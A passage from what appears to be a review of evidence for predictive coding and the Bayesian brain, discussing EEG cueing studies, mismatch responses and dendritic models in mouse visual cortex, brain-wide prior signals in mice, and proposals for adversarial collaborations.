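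Den Ouden, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Limited Evidence for Probabilistic Cueing Effects on Grating‐Evoked Event‐Related Potentials*, used electroencephalography (EEG), scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity, to test whether cues that predict an image change the brain's response to it. They taught 48 people that coloured rings predicted whether a striped disc, or grating, would be horizontal or vertical. Depending on the ring, a given orientation had a probability of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90%. Participants learned these associations, and during training they identified the 90% gratings faster than the 10% ones, by about 0.65 standard deviations of the difference between the two conditions.

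In the main experiment, participants saw a ring and then two gratings on each trial, and judged whether the gratings had the same orientation. The response to the first grating did not differ reliably in any of the six comparisons between gratings of different probability. The Bayes factors, which compare the evidence for an effect with the evidence for no effect, mostly favoured no effect. With 48 participants, a single comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so all six were very unlikely to miss a moderate effect.

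The recordings were sensitive enough to detect an effect of repetition. When the second grating had the same orientation as the first, the response changed from as early as 76 milliseconds after the second grating appeared. The only sign of an effect of expectation came from a computer classifier trained to recognise orientations from the EEG. It did slightly better with 10% gratings than with 90% ones, but only between 281 and 302 milliseconds, and the difference disappeared when the team used the period before the ring as the baseline instead of the period just before the grating.

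This result counts against a specific version of predictive coding, in which the superficial pyramidal cells of the visual cortex mostly signal errors that shrink as a stimulus becomes more probable. It is barely evidence against the Bayesian brain hypothesis, because the participants did use the probabilities during training. A defender of predictive coding can also argue that the rings no longer mattered in the main experiment, because they didn't predict whether the two gratings would match. Den Ouden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a participant's expectations directly. Their design tests whether learning the associations is enough to change the visual response.

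Earlier studies had similar results. The same group had found no effect of expectation on responses to faces, also with 48 people, and den Ouden and colleagues list several earlier null results in people and monkeys, some from samples of only 22 or 23. Monkeys do show effects after weeks of exposure to fixed sequences, but not consistently after shorter training. Brain imaging studies have often found larger signals for surprising stimuli than for expected ones, but the difference seems to come from an increase after surprising stimuli rather than a decrease after expected ones. The pupils also widen after a surprise, which can affect the signal.

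*Evidence for early and late prediction error-associated ERP responses during probabilistic cueing*, a newer EEG study, differs in part from earlier findings. Rare stimuli evoked larger responses than frequent ones, both early and late. The early effect appeared over right visual areas even when the cue-stimulus link was irrelevant to the task, while the later effect depended on the task. As in the earlier work, the whole difference came from a stronger response to unexpected stimuli, with no suppression of the expected ones.

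Both EEG experiments are therefore hard to explain by simple subtraction. In the example of the blended prediction, the remaining error is 0.1 for the expected pattern, 0.5 when both patterns are equally probable and 0.9 for the unexpected one, so the response to an expected stimulus should be as far below the neutral response as the response to an unexpected one is above it. An increase for surprises alone would fit a mechanism that detects rare events and processes them further, which a brain could have without error neurons.

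#### Error responses without error neurons

Recordings from individual cells provide better support for error signals. A running mouse expects the scene to move past at a speed that matches its running. When experimenters break that link, for example by stopping a virtual corridor while the mouse keeps running, neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the primary visual cortex respond to the mismatch. Bastos and colleagues placed the error cells in these superficial layers.

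Mismatch responses could also arise without a separate class of error neuron. *Dendritic predictive coding* (2022) proposes that motor and visual areas jointly encode the flow of the scene, and that the neurons holding the estimates compare prediction with input in their own dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Their activity then changes when running and vision disagree. This would explain why responses to mismatch in the visual cortex seem to mix with responses to the predicted flow. The recordings thus support the claim that the cortex compares predictions with input, but the standard predictive coding circuit, with separate populations for estimates and errors, is one of several mechanisms that could produce them.

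### Prior information across the mouse brain

Bayesian theories of the brain also differ on where priors enter. The brain could combine priors with the evidence only at the end, in decision-making areas, or send them everywhere, including to the first stages of vision. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert et al., 2025) compared these possibilities using recordings from 242 brain regions, which many laboratories had collected with one standard task.

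In one experiment, 139 mice turned a wheel to centre a striped patch that appeared on the left or right of a screen. The probability that it appeared on the right was either 0.2 or 0.8 for blocks of 20 to 100 trials, and the mice got no signal when the block changed. On some trials the patch had zero contrast and was invisible, so the mice could beat chance only by estimating which side was currently more likely. They were right on 58.7% of these trials. An observer who computed the ideal prior from the history of trials, and chose each side with the probability that prior gave it, would be right on 61.1%.

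By this measure the mice look almost Bayesian, but the model that best described their choices uses a different method. It keeps a running average of the mouse's recent choices, giving the most weight to the last five or six. The two methods differ after a mistake. Suppose a mouse guesses left when the invisible patch is on the right, and gets no reward. An ideal learner infers that the patch was on the right and raises the probability of "right" for the next trial. A mouse that averages its own choices raises the probability of "left" instead. The mice performed worse on invisible patches after mistakes than after correct choices, as the running average predicts and the ideal prior does not.

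With the averaging period that the mice used, the shortcut yields only 1.9% fewer correct answers than the ideal method. Someone looking only at overall accuracy could easily have concluded that mice apply Bayes' rule approximately. A supporter of variational inference might try to derive the running average from a restricted belief, but would need to specify a variational family that predicts averaging over choices instead of stimuli.

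#### From the eye's relay to the motor system

Findling and colleagues tried to read the ideal prior from neural activity in the half-second between trials, before any patch appeared. They succeeded in 73 of the 242 regions, or about 30%, compared with about 12 regions expected to pass their threshold by chance. When they combined these recordings with imaging of the cortical surface and applied a stricter correction, 58 regions remained. The strength of the signal varied, and in one session, 160 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in evaluating outcomes, accounted for 28% of the variation in the prior after correction for chance.

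The regions included the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex, the primary visual cortex and several motor areas. Mice might lean or look towards the side they expect, so the team also estimated the prior from video of the animals' posture and eyes. The video carried some information about the prior, but neural activity predicted the part that the video could not explain. The neural activity also matched the mice's running average more closely than it matched the ideal prior.

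These findings count against theories in which the prior enters only when the animal decides. They agree with predictive coding, where higher areas constantly inform lower ones, and an analysis of timing suggests that prior information flows in loops between areas. But a network that estimated the posterior by sampling would also need priors in its early stages. The task gives no sign that the visual cortex subtracts the prior from its input, so it supports widespread Bayesian inference of some kind but not error signals. The findings are also compatible with the null results from EEG, because a visual area might hold information about what is likely to appear without responding less when it does. Training differed too, since den Ouden and colleagues taught their participants the associations in a single session.

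Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, trained male mice to discriminate tones in blocks where one answer earned a larger reward than the other. They could decode the sounds from the auditory cortex whatever rewards the mice expected. The apparent conflict with a prior that reaches the earliest visual areas may arise because the brain treats expectations about probability and reward differently, as decision theory recommends. A Bayesian perceiver should use a sound's probability to identify it, but should consider the reward only when choosing. Separating the effects of probability and reward is a priority for future work.

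### Reviews and tests with rivals

Samara cites recent reviews that find mixed support for both predictive coding and active inference, including Hodson, Mehta and Smith's 2024 paper, *The empirical status of predictive coding and active inference*.

Friston and Parr give a more favourable list of findings that predictive coding can explain. One is that signals travelling up the cortical hierarchy have different rhythms from signals travelling down it. They attribute this to prediction errors passing through a nonlinear step, which multiplies frequencies, while predictions mix linearly. Because the finding was already known, explaining it supports the theory less than predicting it in advance would have.

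Evidence is hard to add up across studies that use different species, stimuli and definitions of surprise. To make this more systematic, *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (2026) uses several language models to score how far papers support particular hypotheses. Any such total depends on what researchers publish, and null results are less likely to reach a journal.

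In 2025 Aizenbud and a large group of neuroscientists described a community experiment on the neural mechanisms of predictive processing. It was run through OpenScope, a programme in which the Allen Institute records from animals for outside researchers. *Local learning is all you need* (2026), which compares predictive coding networks with the brain, cites their paper. A shared dataset would let researchers check whether mismatch responses in different tasks have a common source. It would be most informative if researchers who attribute these responses to error neurons, and those who attribute them to dendrites or adaptation, stated beforehand which cells should respond and when.

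In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree on an experiment and on what each theory predicts before anyone collects data. Kearney describes such collaborations between supporters of active inference and those of integrated information theory and neurorepresentationalism, which treats conscious experience as the brain's detailed representation of the body and its surroundings. Since these are theories of consciousness, a result would bear on active inference as an account of experience but would provide little evidence about its claims on perception and learning. A similar test of free energy minimisation could start with the neuron cultures. Both sides could fit their learning rules to the same first ten sessions and then compare their predictions for the other ninety.
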